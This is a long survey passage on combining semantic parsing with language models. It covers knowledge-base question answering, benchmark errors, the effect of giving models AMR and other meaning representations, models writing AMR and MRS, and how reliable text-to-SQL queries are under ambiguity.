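An early way to combine a parser with a language model was to use the model only when the parser found no answer. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, the 2023 paper that moved WebQuestionsSP to Wikidata, did this with a parser called WikiSP. Its developers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA, an open language model, to write SPARQL. Wikidata identifies relations by codes such as P176, which they thought a model could not memorise. WikiSP therefore writes "manufacturer" instead of P176, and other software substitutes the code.

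WikiSP answered 76% of the development questions and 65% of the test questions correctly. If its query returned a result, the system showed that result and how it had interpreted the question. Otherwise, it showed GPT-3's answer, introduced by "GPT-3 guesses that". According to the developers, this combination gave useful answers to 96% of the development questions.

The rule is a weak test of whether to trust the parser, because a wrong query can also return an answer. In one of the paper's examples, WikiSP looked up where the film *A Bronx Tale* was shot, but the user wanted to know where it is set. The user had to notice the mistake and reject the answer before seeing GPT-3's guess.

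### Familiar, recombined and unseen relations

WebQuestionsSP mostly tests parsers on relations that also occur in its training questions. *Beyond I.I.D* (2020) introduced GrailQA, a set of 64,331 questions about Freebase, to test three levels of generalisation. Suppose that a parser's training questions cover who directed a film and where a person was born, but not who composed a film's music:

| Level | Example of a test question |
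|---|---|
| Familiar | Who directed *Jaws*? |
| Recombined | Where was the director of *Jaws* born? |
| Unseen | Who composed the music for *Jaws*? |

(Researchers call these levels "i.i.d.", "compositional" and "zero-shot".)

*Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) explains why querying a knowledge base is harder than text-to-SQL, where the system usually receives the relevant tables with the question. A Freebase parser has to find the relevant relations itself, and it easily overfits to the ones it saw in training.

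*KBQA-R1* reports these F1 scores on GrailQA's development questions:

| System | Familiar | Recombined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARG-KBQA, GPT-3.5 with prompting | 51.5% | 41.8% | 52.1% |
| TIARA, a fine-tuned parser | 91.2% | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| KBQA-o1, a step-by-step parser | 85.5% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| KBQA-R1 | 91.5% | 82.5% | 85.2% |

Three of the four systems did better on unseen relations than on new combinations. A likely reason is that Freebase relations have readable English names, such as "film.actor.film", so a system can look up an unfamiliar relation by name. It has no similar list for unfamiliar structures.

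KBQA-R1 builds its query from a few kinds of action, such as following a relation, taking the overlap of two sets, or counting. It receives the result of each action before choosing the next. When it proposes a relation, other software compares it with the relations the entity has, then either uses the closest match or rejects the proposal. Without this check, its overall F1 on GrailQA fell from 86.1% to 67.1%. When the model had to write all its actions at once, without feedback, the score fell to 49.8%.

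The system uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. To train it, the developers had a larger model write reasoning to accompany the correct actions, and the small model learned to imitate the examples that reached the right answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for the F1 of its answers. On WebQuestionsSP it scored 83.4%, compared with 78.9% for TIARA.

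The developers also tested four much larger general models, including GPT-5.3-codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 questions from three Freebase tests. These models averaged 52–57% when they wrote SPARQL directly and 64–72% when they used KBQA-R1's actions. KBQA-R1 scored 79.0%. Building queries from small, checked steps helped even strong models that had no special training. KBQA-R1's lead is harder to interpret, because it had trained on questions from the same tests and could have learned their conventions.

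### Parsing, reading and walking compared

*Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Llama model to follow links through Freebase without writing a query. The model has one tool, which takes a list of entities and returns the facts connected to them. To create training examples, a larger model was given each question's correct SPARQL query as a guide and used the tool to follow the query's path. The small model learned to imitate these examples, then was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised unnecessary searches.

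Most of the improvement came from imitation. The untrained model with the tool scored about 50% on WebQuestionsSP, less than it scored from memory. Imitation raised the score to about 90%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.7%. The finished system writes no logical forms, but the examples it learned from depended on logical forms written by annotators.

The paper compares the system with others by Hits@1, a measure that usually gives full credit for one correct answer:

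| System | Method | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, best prompt | memory only | 62.2% | 42.0% | 28.8% |
| ChatKBQA | writes a full query | 86.4% | 86.0% | – |
| Explore-on-Graph | reads facts fetched in advance | 92.8% | 82.6% | 92.1% |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | walks the graph | 91.7% | 88.7% | 90.0% |

Of the three methods, the reader did best on two tests, but the walker and the full parser both beat it on ComplexWebQuestions, where questions more often involve several steps and conditions. ChatKBQA was at a disadvantage because it used Llama 2, an older model.

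Hits@1 hides a difference that matters for questions with several answers. Liu and colleagues list both kinds of score on WebQuestionsSP for RoG, which reads paths retrieved from the graph, and DecAF, which produces logical forms as well as direct answers:

| System | Hits@1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoG | 85.7% | 70.8% |
| DecAF | 82.1% | 78.8% |

RoG was better than DecAF at finding one correct answer but worse at returning the right set of answers. SEMPRE and jacana differed in the same way in 2014.

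### Finding the starting point

KBQA-R1 and Search-on-Graph-R1 received the correct Freebase entry for each name in the question. Their scores therefore don't measure entity linking, which caused many of the errors in earlier systems.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Open-World Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Knowledge Graph*, tested what happens when a system has to find the entry itself. All the systems in this table used GPT-4o-mini, and the scores are Hits@1:

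| System | WebQuestionsSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 65.8% | 35.6% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 55.3% | 39.0% |
| Think-on-Graph | 71.4% | 48.7% |
| AnchorRAG | 74.1% | 63.4% |

Plan-on-Graph, an agent that follows links in the knowledge graph, did worse on WebQuestionsSP than the same model without a knowledge base. AnchorRAG, the researchers' own system, starts from up to three possible entries. It chooses them partly by whether their relations fit the question, so "Romney" in a question about universities should lead to an entry with a relation for education. When it chose entries by name alone, its GrailQA score fell from 63.4% to 42.8%.

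Even AnchorRAG improved on the model's memory by only 8 points on WebQuestionsSP, compared with almost 30 for Search-on-Graph-R1. Entity linking explains only part of the difference, because the two systems used different models and AnchorRAG had no special training. But a user who types an ordinary name would probably see a gain of less than 30 points.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 knowledge-base benchmarks and found that, on average, only 57% of the answers were correct. The figure was 49% for ComplexWebQuestions and 30% for GrailQA. They checked only 60 GrailQA questions, so its true figure could plausibly be from about 20% to 43%.

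Some questions have no single right answer, such as "What does George Wilson do for a living?", which could refer to several athletes or to a character in *The Great Gatsby*. Some answer labels are incomplete, such as one that lists only Lindsay Lohan for a question that fits many American actresses. Exact-match scoring also rejects "Australian dollar" as the answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?", because the accepted answer is "AUD".

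*How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) found similar problems in PathQuestion, whose questions come from templates. One question refers to a "daughter", but the corresponding entry is Joseph P. Kennedy Sr. The researchers used a language model to find such cases and do not treat the number it flagged as an error rate.

KBQA-R1 can score 86.1% on GrailQA even if most of the answers are wrong, because the benchmark pairs its questions with logical forms for an old copy of Freebase. A system that runs the right query on that copy gets the same outdated answers as the benchmark and receives full marks, while a model with newer knowledge loses marks. These tests can therefore show whether a system writes the intended query, but they exaggerate the benefit of giving a model a knowledge base.

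Zhang and colleagues also built a replacement dataset, KGQAGen-10k, from current Wikidata facts. A language model writes each question along with an answer and a SPARQL query, and the question is kept only if the query returns that answer. In a sample of 300, 96% of the answers were correct.

### Which questions still benefit?

The best evidence for rare facts comes from KERAG's tests on Head-to-Tail, a set of mostly simple questions grouped by how popular their subjects are. KERAG used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Its developers had a model reason through the training questions, then fine-tuned KERAG on the reasoning that led to correct answers and on the correct answers alone for the other questions. Another language model judged the results:

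| System | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 50.2% | 16.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o writing SPARQL | 79.9% | 3.5% | 16.6% |
| WikiSP | 85.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| KERAG | 90.8% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell as subjects became less popular, but KERAG scored 88.3% on the most popular subjects and 92.5% on the least popular. KERAG's score was lower on popular subjects partly because they have more facts to read and more ambiguous names. The knowledge base thus helped most where the model's memory was weakest. Reading facts from it worked somewhat better than writing a full query.

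On CRAG, a harder set whose knowledge base is available only through fixed functions, GPT-4o scored 34.1% alone and 36.2% with the functions, while KERAG scored 73.2%. But KERAG answered 20.2% of the questions wrongly. GPT-4o with the functions answered 4.7% wrongly and usually gave no answer. Replacing Llama with DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, reduced KERAG's wrong answers to 10.9%.

None of these studies tested the same model with an ordinary web search, which is the alternative most users have in 2026. The closest comparison comes from Baek and colleagues, who tested text search, SQL, SPARQL and another graph query language on questions written for each kind of source. With GPT-5.4, text search found acceptable results for 28% of the questions written for the other three sources, compared with 15–22% for each structured source on questions written for the others. Text search did well mainly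 on the Wikidata questions, because Wikipedia covers many of the same facts. Writing SPARQL for Wikidata was also unreliable. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 got the right result for at most 73% of the Wikidata questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for at most 62% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for at most 83%.

There is therefore good evidence that knowledge bases are better than a model's memory for rare facts, but not that they are better than web search. The evidence is even weaker for recent facts. A maintained knowledge base such as Wikidata could supply facts newer than a model's training data, but most of these tests use a copy of Freebase that hasn't been updated in years.

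A full query is the better choice when the answer depends on every matching entry, as with complete lists, counts and rankings, provided that the knowledge base has the relevant facts. The query is best built in small steps, as in KBQA-R1 and CCoR. A query can answer "What is the tallest mountain?" even though the question names no entity from which to start reading or walking the graph. Search-on-Graph-R1 was trained without the GrailQA questions that lack a starting entity, because its tool could not handle them. For a single fact about a named person or place, reading or walking the graph works about as well as full parsing and sometimes better.

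## Does a language model understand better when given a meaning representation?

A meaning representation makes explicit who did what to whom in the user's sentence. A parser derives it from that sentence, so it adds no facts about the world, whereas querying a knowledge base can give a language model facts it lacks. If the representation improved the model's answers, that would suggest the model misses some of the structure in ordinary sentences.

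### Adding AMR to the prompt

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, tested GPT-4 on five tasks, most of which AMR had reportedly helped earlier systems to do. An automatic parser produced an AMR graph for each input. The prompt contained the text and the graph, and in the translation task, for example, it told the model to refer to the graph if that helped. The researchers did not train GPT-4 on AMR. They compared its answers with those it gave from the text alone:

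| Task | Score, text only | Change with AMR | Inputs helped | Inputs hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.3 | −3.0 | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Translating English into German | 27.5 | −0.8 | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Detecting logical fallacies | 55.6 | −0.5 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Extracting events from biomedical text | 39.7 | −3.9 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Text-to-SQL, on Spider | 43.8 | +0.6 | 4.9% | 4.3% |

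(The translation score is BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference.)

AMR hurt more inputs than it helped on every task except text-to-SQL. It could still be useful if a system could predict which inputs it would help and add graphs only to those. Jin and colleagues looked for predictors among 143 features of the inputs. The strongest correlation with whether AMR helped was only −0.06, for the number of names in the text. A classifier trained to predict when AMR would help had an F1 of 34%, against 16% for random guessing.

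One clear weakness of AMR is that it represents idioms literally. In the AMR for "Her swan song disappointed her fans", the word "swan" modifies "song", so the graph looks more like the one for "Her bird song disappointed her fans" than the one for "Her final performance disappointed her fans". On two sets of paraphrase questions with slang, adding AMR lowered GPT-4's score by 6.6 and 8.8 points.

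AMR might be more useful for long texts, in which it is harder to keep track of people and events. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, tested this with three small open models. The best result was for summaries of chat conversations. With no examples in the prompt, AMR raised the similarity between Llama 3.1's summaries and human ones from 66% to 76%. But three worked examples without AMR raised it to 78%, and adding AMR to those examples gained only one more point. With three examples, AMR lowered Mistral's score from 80% to 77%.

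On other tasks, the length of the text made no clear difference to whether AMR helped. AMR did not improve Llama's answers to questions about sets of ten documents, and it lowered the F1 on SQuAD's short passages from 59% to 52%. On conversations, AMR therefore seems to have helped by substituting for good examples, which are easier to supply than AMR graphs.

### A hint without a parse

An, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Semantic Parsing for Large Language Models*, had a language model produce the semantic analyses itself, in whatever form it chose. They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. These are the averages:

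| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Task alone | 75.4 |
| Task with a finished analysis | 72.5 |
| Task with a request to write an analysis | 74.4 |
| Task with "Let's think step by step" | 75.0 |
| Task with a hint to use semantic parsing | 77.3 |

The largest drop was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a finished analysis lowered the score from 61.8 to 50.5. The hint worked better than the analyses, although it was only an instruction to use semantic parsing to understand the sentence, with no analysis in the prompt and no need for the model to write one. The hint also raised the average score of GPT-4o-mini from 79.4 to 81.3 and that of Llama 3 70B from 79.3 to 80.3.

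An and colleagues suggest that the hint makes a model draw on its own ability to parse. Their experiment can't establish this, because a request to read the sentence carefully might have had the same effect. The only other general instruction they tested was to think step by step, which suits arithmetic better than judging sentences. The result is evidence that the prompt's wording affects scores, but only weak evidence about semantic parsing.

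### Plain language and more familiar notations

A possible reason for the poor results is that models encounter little AMR in their training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SR-LLM*, therefore rewrote the structures in ordinary English. Simple rules turned each triple in a graph into a sentence, such as "person is the doer of the action view", and a language model smoothed this into "One person saw something". The researchers did the same with grammar trees and first-order logic, then averaged the results for the three kinds of structure. The table shows the average change over ten tasks, in points, compared with the text alone:

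| Model | Original notation | Plain English | Tasks improved by plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | −3.2 | +2.9 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.1 | +1.3 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.3 | −0.1 | 4 of 10 |

All three models did better when the meaning representation was written in plain English than when it was in its original notation. But the benefit of the plain English version over the text alone shrank as the models got stronger, and was gone with GPT-4o-mini.

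Chudoba, Wiktorski and Alyaev, in *Revisiting Structured Representation Use in LLM*, tried notations that models are more likely to know from training. They compared AMR with triples like those in a knowledge base and with Python code. Five models did four tasks, with 500 inputs each. These are the average changes from the text alone:

| Task | AMR | Triples | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims about protein interactions | +6.3 | +13.5 | +12.6 |
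| Recognising paraphrases | +0.3 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Translating English into German | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sorting news by topic | −3.0 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

Weak models gained the most. On the protein task, the score of Granite 3.3, which has 2 billion weights, rose from 38.6 to 59.6 with AMR and to 73.8 with Python, while the score of the much stronger gpt-oss-20B fell slightly with every notation. The pattern has exceptions, since Granite got worse at sorting news, and GPT-4o-mini gained 12 points on the protein task with triples.

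Two features of the experiment make the gains hard to attribute to structure. First, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the structures in the main comparison, so a weaker model also received a stronger model's interpretation of the sentence. When GPT-4.1-nano wrote its own triples and code, it generally did worse than with GPT-4o-mini's. Second, the new prompts included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which the text-only prompts lacked. The prompt mattered more than the choice of notation on the protein task, where AMR raised Granite's score to 59.6 with the new prompts but lowered it to 19.2 with the prompt style from Jin and colleagues' study.

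### Training models to use the structures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 on their ten tasks, one on text alone and the other with a structure included in half of the training examples. The second version did much better on several tasks. The researchers presented this as the first demonstration that such structures could substantially improve a language model.

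Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, could not reproduce this result. They trained the same model on nine of the ten tasks, searched for a suitable learning rate for each version, and averaged several training runs:

| Task | *SR-LLM*, text only | *SR-LLM*, with structures | Nguyen and colleagues, text only | Nguyen and colleagues, with AMR |
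|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| SNLI | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Text-to-SQL, on Spider | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

In SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With three options, the score of 35.5 in *SR-LLM* is hardly better than guessing. BERT, a much older and smaller model, gets about 91% right. The structures had apparently improved a model that had not learned the task properly from text. Nguyen and colleagues could not find the exact fault because they did not have the original code, but the low starting scores alone make the reported gains unreliable.

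They also tested Qwen3-8B and trained models separately on each task. Of 36 comparisons between text alone and text with AMR, only two showed a statistically significant difference, one favouring text alone and the other favouring text with AMR. At the usual threshold of 5%, chance would produce about 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 such differences.

Scores above 90 leave little room for improvement, so Nguyen and colleagues added four tasks with longer inputs. These included news summarisation and LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension on which Llama scored about 55%. AMR did not meaningfully improve results on these tasks either. The main experiments used models with about 8 billion weights. In a single run with a Llama model with 70 billion weights, AMR raised some scores and lowered others.

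### Notation, parser errors or nothing new?

Jin and colleagues explain the notation problem by analogy with arithmetic. It takes a simpler program to add 388 + 12 than to add "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve", and a good meaning representation should simplify language tasks in the same way. Suppose g turns a sentence x into some representation, and a program h turns that into an answer. A researcher who can design or train h should choose the representation that permits the simplest h. With a finished language model, h is fixed, and the best choice is the g that minimises the expected error

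E[δ(h(g(x)), y)]

where y is the right answer and δ measures how far the model's answer is from it. Since the model learned mainly from ordinary text, the best representation for it may be the sentence itself.

This can explain why AMR hurts untrained models, but they are not simply unable to read it. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 the graphs for 50 pairs of sentences and asked it to list their similarities and differences, then judge whether the sentences were paraphrases. The lists were nearly perfect, with an F1 of 97%, but the final judgements agreed with the lists only 80% of the time. GPT-4 had more trouble deciding which differences mattered than reading the graphs.

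Nguyen and colleagues tested the notation explanation more directly. They first trained models to turn AMR graphs back into sentences. The models learned to do this almost as well as the best specialised system (46 BLEU for Llama, compared with 47.4). They then trained these models on the tasks with AMR. The models still did no better than those trained on text alone, so unfamiliar notation cannot be the main reason AMR failed to help after training.

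*SR-LLM* contains the strongest evidence that parser errors matter. For each task, the researchers picked 70 AMR graphs with ambiguities or structural flaws, corrected them, and tested three models with both versions. In the original notation, the flawed graphs lowered all 15 reported scores by 1.7 to 7.7 points, while the corrected graphs changed them by between −1.7 and +1.4 points. Bad graphs can therefore do harm, but the test did not measure how often an ordinary parser produces graphs as bad as these. Correcting the graphs removed most of the harm but did not make AMR useful in its original notation. Only corrected graphs rewritten in plain English raised every score, by 0.7 to 5.5 points.

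Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between human-made and automatic graphs, but they had only 131 suitable sentences. Their task, finding names, may also depend little on the relations in a graph.

The remaining explanation is that the models already get this information from the text. Nguyen and colleagues tested it by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the relations in 178 AMR graphs in plain English. They then measured how well other models could predict these descriptions, using *perplexity*:

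exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of the n tokens in a description. Lower values mean that the description is less surprising. If AMR told a model something new about a sentence's relations, adding the graph should lower the perplexity. As a control, the researchers added only the labels of the graph's nodes, without the relations between them:

| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and AMR | Sentence and node labels |
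|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1, trained to read AMR | 4.66 | 4.20 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3 | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen3, trained to read AMR | 3.98 | 3.79 | 3.79 |

AMR made the descriptions easier to predict, but a list of labels worked about as well. The relations, which are the main reason for using AMR, contributed almost nothing. This was also true of the models trained to read AMR, so an inability to understand the relations is unlikely to explain the result.

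The probe used sentences from a paraphrase test on which the trained models already scored over 90%, so AMR could still add information about harder sentences. For ordinary sentences, the evidence suggests that current models already extract the relations AMR records. Notation and parser errors help explain why adding AMR often makes results worse instead of leaving them unchanged.

### Can language models write meaning representations?

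Even if models already extract these relations, they were not good at writing AMR in 2023. Ettinger, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are An Expert Linguistic Annotator*, gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 five examples each and asked for the AMR of 30 sentences. Every output had the basic form of an AMR graph, and 70–80% identified the main event. But only about a tenth of GPT-4's graphs were acceptable as a whole, and none of the other models' were.

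Ettinger and colleagues also scored GPT-4's graphs with *Smatch*, which matches the nodes of two graphs as well as possible and then computes an F1 score over their triples. On sentences from the standard AMR collection, GPT-4 scored 0.51 even after the researchers had repaired its formatting by hand, while AMRBART, a specialised parser, scored 0.78.

Training makes a large difference. *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing* (Ho, 2025) reports that straightforward fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 reached a Smatch of 0.804, compared with 0.854 for one of the best AMR systems.

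Zhang, Meng and Bos (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Semantic Parsing*, had similar success with Discourse Representation Structures. Unlike AMR, these record the scope of "not" and "every", and they label each word with a numbered sense from the dictionary WordNet. The best of several small models, trained on 9,560 examples, scored 90.7 on a 100-point version of Smatch, compared with 87.4 for the best earlier system.

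The models had more trouble with senses missing from their training data. In a sentence about birdwatching, a "hobby" is a small falcon, which WordNet lists as hobby.n.03, but the best model chose a different sense. The researchers then looked up each word in WordNet and added the definitions to the prompt, both in training and in testing. On 500 difficult sentences, the average similarity between the model's choice and the right sense rose from 42.5 to 70.4, where 100 is a perfect match. The model still got some senses wrong, such as "pen" for a female swan.

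*Minimal Recursion Semantics*, or MRS, makes it possible to compare reading and writing on the same sentences. An MRS lists a sentence's predicates and links each one to its arguments. It can leave the order of "every" and "some" undecided, so one MRS can cover both readings of "Every sample contains some element". A hand-written grammar of English defines which predicates exist, and a program called ACE uses the grammar to translate in both directions. Dan (2026), in *Scoring Both Directions*, compared ACE with two Claude models that had three examples in their prompts:

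| System | MRS to sentence, BLEU | Sentence to MRS, F1 | MRS exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.3 | 65.5 | 1.4% |
| ACE | 61.8 | 91.0 | 50.5% |

(ACE's BLEU score covers only the 79% of inputs for which it produced a sentence.)

Opus wrote sentences about as well as a network that scored 77.2 BLEU after training on roughly a million examples. BLEU only compares wording, so Dan also parsed the models' sentences with ACE and compared the results with the original MRS. Opus's sentences scored 89.8 on this test and the original sentences scored 91.0, so Opus kept nearly all of the meaning that the MRS recorded. Memorisation explains little of Opus's performance, because replacing a noun in both the MRS and the reference sentence lowered BLEU by only about 3 points.

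On the other hand, many errors involved the grammar's conventions. For example, the grammar treats "send back" as one predicate, but both models split it in two. It also distinguishes _find_v_1 from _find_v_mental, and the models sometimes chose the wrong one. Opus named only 74% of the predicates exactly, but its F1 was 84 when Dan ignored such distinctions and compared only the basic words. ACE also had an advantage, since the correct answers came from its own grammar and it had learned to rank analyses partly from these same sentences.

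### Writing a notation and grasping a meaning

A model can understand a sentence without knowing that WordNet lists the falcon as the third sense of "hobby", or that a particular grammar has a separate predicate for mental finding. Most fluent English speakers don't know these things either. The effect of training also suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning conventions. Llama 3.2 is a much weaker model than GPT-4, yet after fine-tuning it wrote far better AMR. The training more likely taught it AMR's rules than made it better than GPT-4 at understanding English.

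People also find formal notation harder than ordinary language. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tests people and models on a task about relations between people, presented in either English or abstract notation. With the notation, human accuracy fell from 85% to 74% and the models' average fell from 95% to 80%. The difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

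Ettinger and colleagues also asked their models, in plain English, to identify each event, its participants and its modifiers, and errors were about as common as in the AMR graphs. In "He woke to an angry house and darkness in the windows", GPT-4 wrongly identified two separate events whether it wrote AMR or English. This is good evidence that the AMR format was not the only problem. But the English task still required a linguistic analysis that many people who understand the sentence could not give.

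Some of the errors in MRS may also reflect misreadings. Opus recovered only 84% of the links even between predicates it had named correctly, compared with 95% for ACE, and the scores don't show whether it misunderstood the sentence or was unfamiliar with a rule for connecting its parts. Questions about what a sentence implies avoid this problem, because they require no special notation or grammatical terms. SNLI consists of such questions, and the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained answered about 91% of them correctly with or without AMR.

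## Do formal queries make answers more reliable?

Giving a language model a meaning representation did little to improve the model's own answers. A formal query could still make a system more reliable, because people can inspect, rerun and check the query. Liang had this kind of reliability in mind when he told Potts in 2022 that the language models of the time could not be "correct by construction", because they emerge from training on data rather than being built piece by piece.

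A system is *correct by construction* if its design guarantees that its output has some property. For example, a database's executor filters, joins and counts by fixed rules, so its result follows exactly from the query and the data. A language model that answers directly produces probable text, and nothing in that process ensures that a count is right.

Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, argues that without formal steps to inspect, nobody can distinguish a language model's correct answer from one it confidently made up. People trust a program because they can run it and observe the results, whether or not they trust the programmer. The grammar in Coppola's own system produced the right logical form for all 33 test sentences, but none of them was ambiguous. For ordinary sentences, he relies on a language model to resolve ambiguity first. The formal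 guarantee covers only the steps after that, so if the model's reading is wrong, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is exact.

### One question, two valid queries

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a shop's table of orders has six rows:

| order_id | customer | order_date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2026-11-02 |
| 2 | Ben | 2026-11-03 |
| 3 | Ana | 2026-11-12 |
| 4 | Cara | 2026-11-20 |
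| 5 | Cara | 2026-12-01 |
| 6 | Ana | 2026-12-03 |

The manager asks, "How many customers ordered last month?" If "last month" means November, the query is:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30';
```

It returns 3, for Ana, Ben and Cara. If "last month" means the past 30 days, the dates become 6 November and 5 December, and the result is 2, because Ben's only order was too early. Both queries are valid translations of the question. A third query, with COUNT(\*) in place of COUNT(DISTINCT customer), returns 4 for either period because it counts orders instead of customers. This query is wrong, but it also runs without an error.

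Execution guarantees that exactly three different names in this table have an order dated in November. Anyone who reruns the first query on the same data will get the same result. It does not guarantee that the manager meant November, that the table includes every order, or that "Ana" is one person. If m is the query that would express what the manager meant, q̂ the query that the system wrote and D the data, the answer matches the manager's meaning when

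Exec(D, q̂) = Exec(D, m)

The database computes the left side exactly, but it has no access to m.

The formal query does have one advantage over the bare answer 3, because its WHERE line shows the dates of the period the system chose. But this helps only a user who reads that line and realises that the system could have chosen another period.

### Choices that systems don't mention

Many wrong queries run without an error message. *TAHOE* (2026) gives the example of a query that returns only one row when the user wants every tied result. To catch such an error, someone has to check the result against a known answer or check the query against what the user meant.

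In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested whether models tell the user about such choices. One of their examples is a request for the average rental price per day of a group of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average number of days gives $6/4 = $1.50.

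The researchers built 204 tests of this kind on real databases. Each test had three versions of a request, one that left the choice open and two that each specified one of the readings. The prompt told the model to state any assumption that mattered and to add SQL for other readings. These are the results for open requests, counting only the tests in which the model could compute both readings when asked for each separately:

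| Model | Returned both readings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

The models mentioned that there was a choice of readings in only 38–70% of the 204 tests. When a model left out a reading, it could compute that reading on request 72–94% of the time. These models already had most of the necessary ability, so a more capable model would not necessarily solve the problem. Ties were the hardest case, and even Sonnet, the best of the four models, returned both readings in only one of the 22 tests about them.

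Such choices are common in existing questions too. Xu and colleagues found 156 questions in BIRD's development set, about one in ten, whose answer changes under another reading. One asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a certain kind of transaction. BIRD's reference query counts rows and returns 2,260, but counting each account once gives 55, which is surely what most people would want. On 79 such questions, accepting either reading raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%. So some of the errors that benchmarks record are disagreements over a choice the question left open.

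### Do users notice?

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 BIRD tasks to 20 people who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial interface that wrote SQL with GPT-4o, and ten wrote the SQL themselves. The interface users took 31% less time per task but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant with so few people (p = 0.08), and some of it came from one session in which the interface kept timing out.

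In 34 of the first group's 65 wrong answers, the query had run normally and returned a plausible result. The users could see and edit the SQL, but they submitted these answers anyway. For the question "How many authors are named Adam?", four of the ten submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams, which returned 39 instead of 21. The study did not record how many errors users caught before submitting, so it can't show how often people notice them.

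People who wrote their own SQL made the same kind of mistake. Of their 43 wrong answers, 26 came from queries that ran and looked plausible. Excluding tasks with no answer at all, the share is slightly over 60% in both groups, so silent errors are a risk of SQL itself. Using a language model adds another difficulty, because the person who has to check the query did not write it.

Better displays can make checking easier. In a study of 30 people that Ipeirotis and Zheng summarise, an interface called SQLucid linked parts of the query to plain-English explanations. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for two earlier designs. But another study found that explanations, diagrams and dialogues did not significantly improve on editing the SQL directly. All these results come from people who chose to take part in a test, and a busy manager who can't read SQL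 would probably check less.

Automatic checks are not yet a good substitute. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) describes a system that uses a score to decide whether to withhold an answer. When the researchers planted errors in correct answers, the score's fixed-rule checks caught every error they were meant to catch, and checks by a language model led the system to withhold 70–90%. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had actually produced. It also withheld about a third or more of the correct answers used as controls, so it separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the planted-error test suggested.

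### Asking and refusing

A system that recognises an ambiguous question can ask what the user means. Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *ABISS*, tested this with ten models and a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. Each ambiguous question occurred twice, with a different meaning each time, so a model that always guessed the same one would usually be wrong at least once. These are the average scores on ambiguous questions about BIRD databases:

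| Condition | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| Model knows the type of ambiguity but must answer at once | 20.3% |
| Model decides for itself whether the question is ambiguous, and may ask | 53.7% |
| Model knows the type of ambiguity and may ask | 64.6% |
| Model receives the intended meaning in advance | 72.4% |

Asking for clarification helped greatly, and after a useful reply the models wrote SQL almost as well as when they had the intended meaning from the start. But they often failed to recognise when to ask, classifying about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the two best classifiers, asked for clarification on only 3% of those questions, but on about 60% of them when told the type of ambiguity. Nine of the ten models were open models with at most 125 billion weights, and real users may give less helpful replies than the simulated one.

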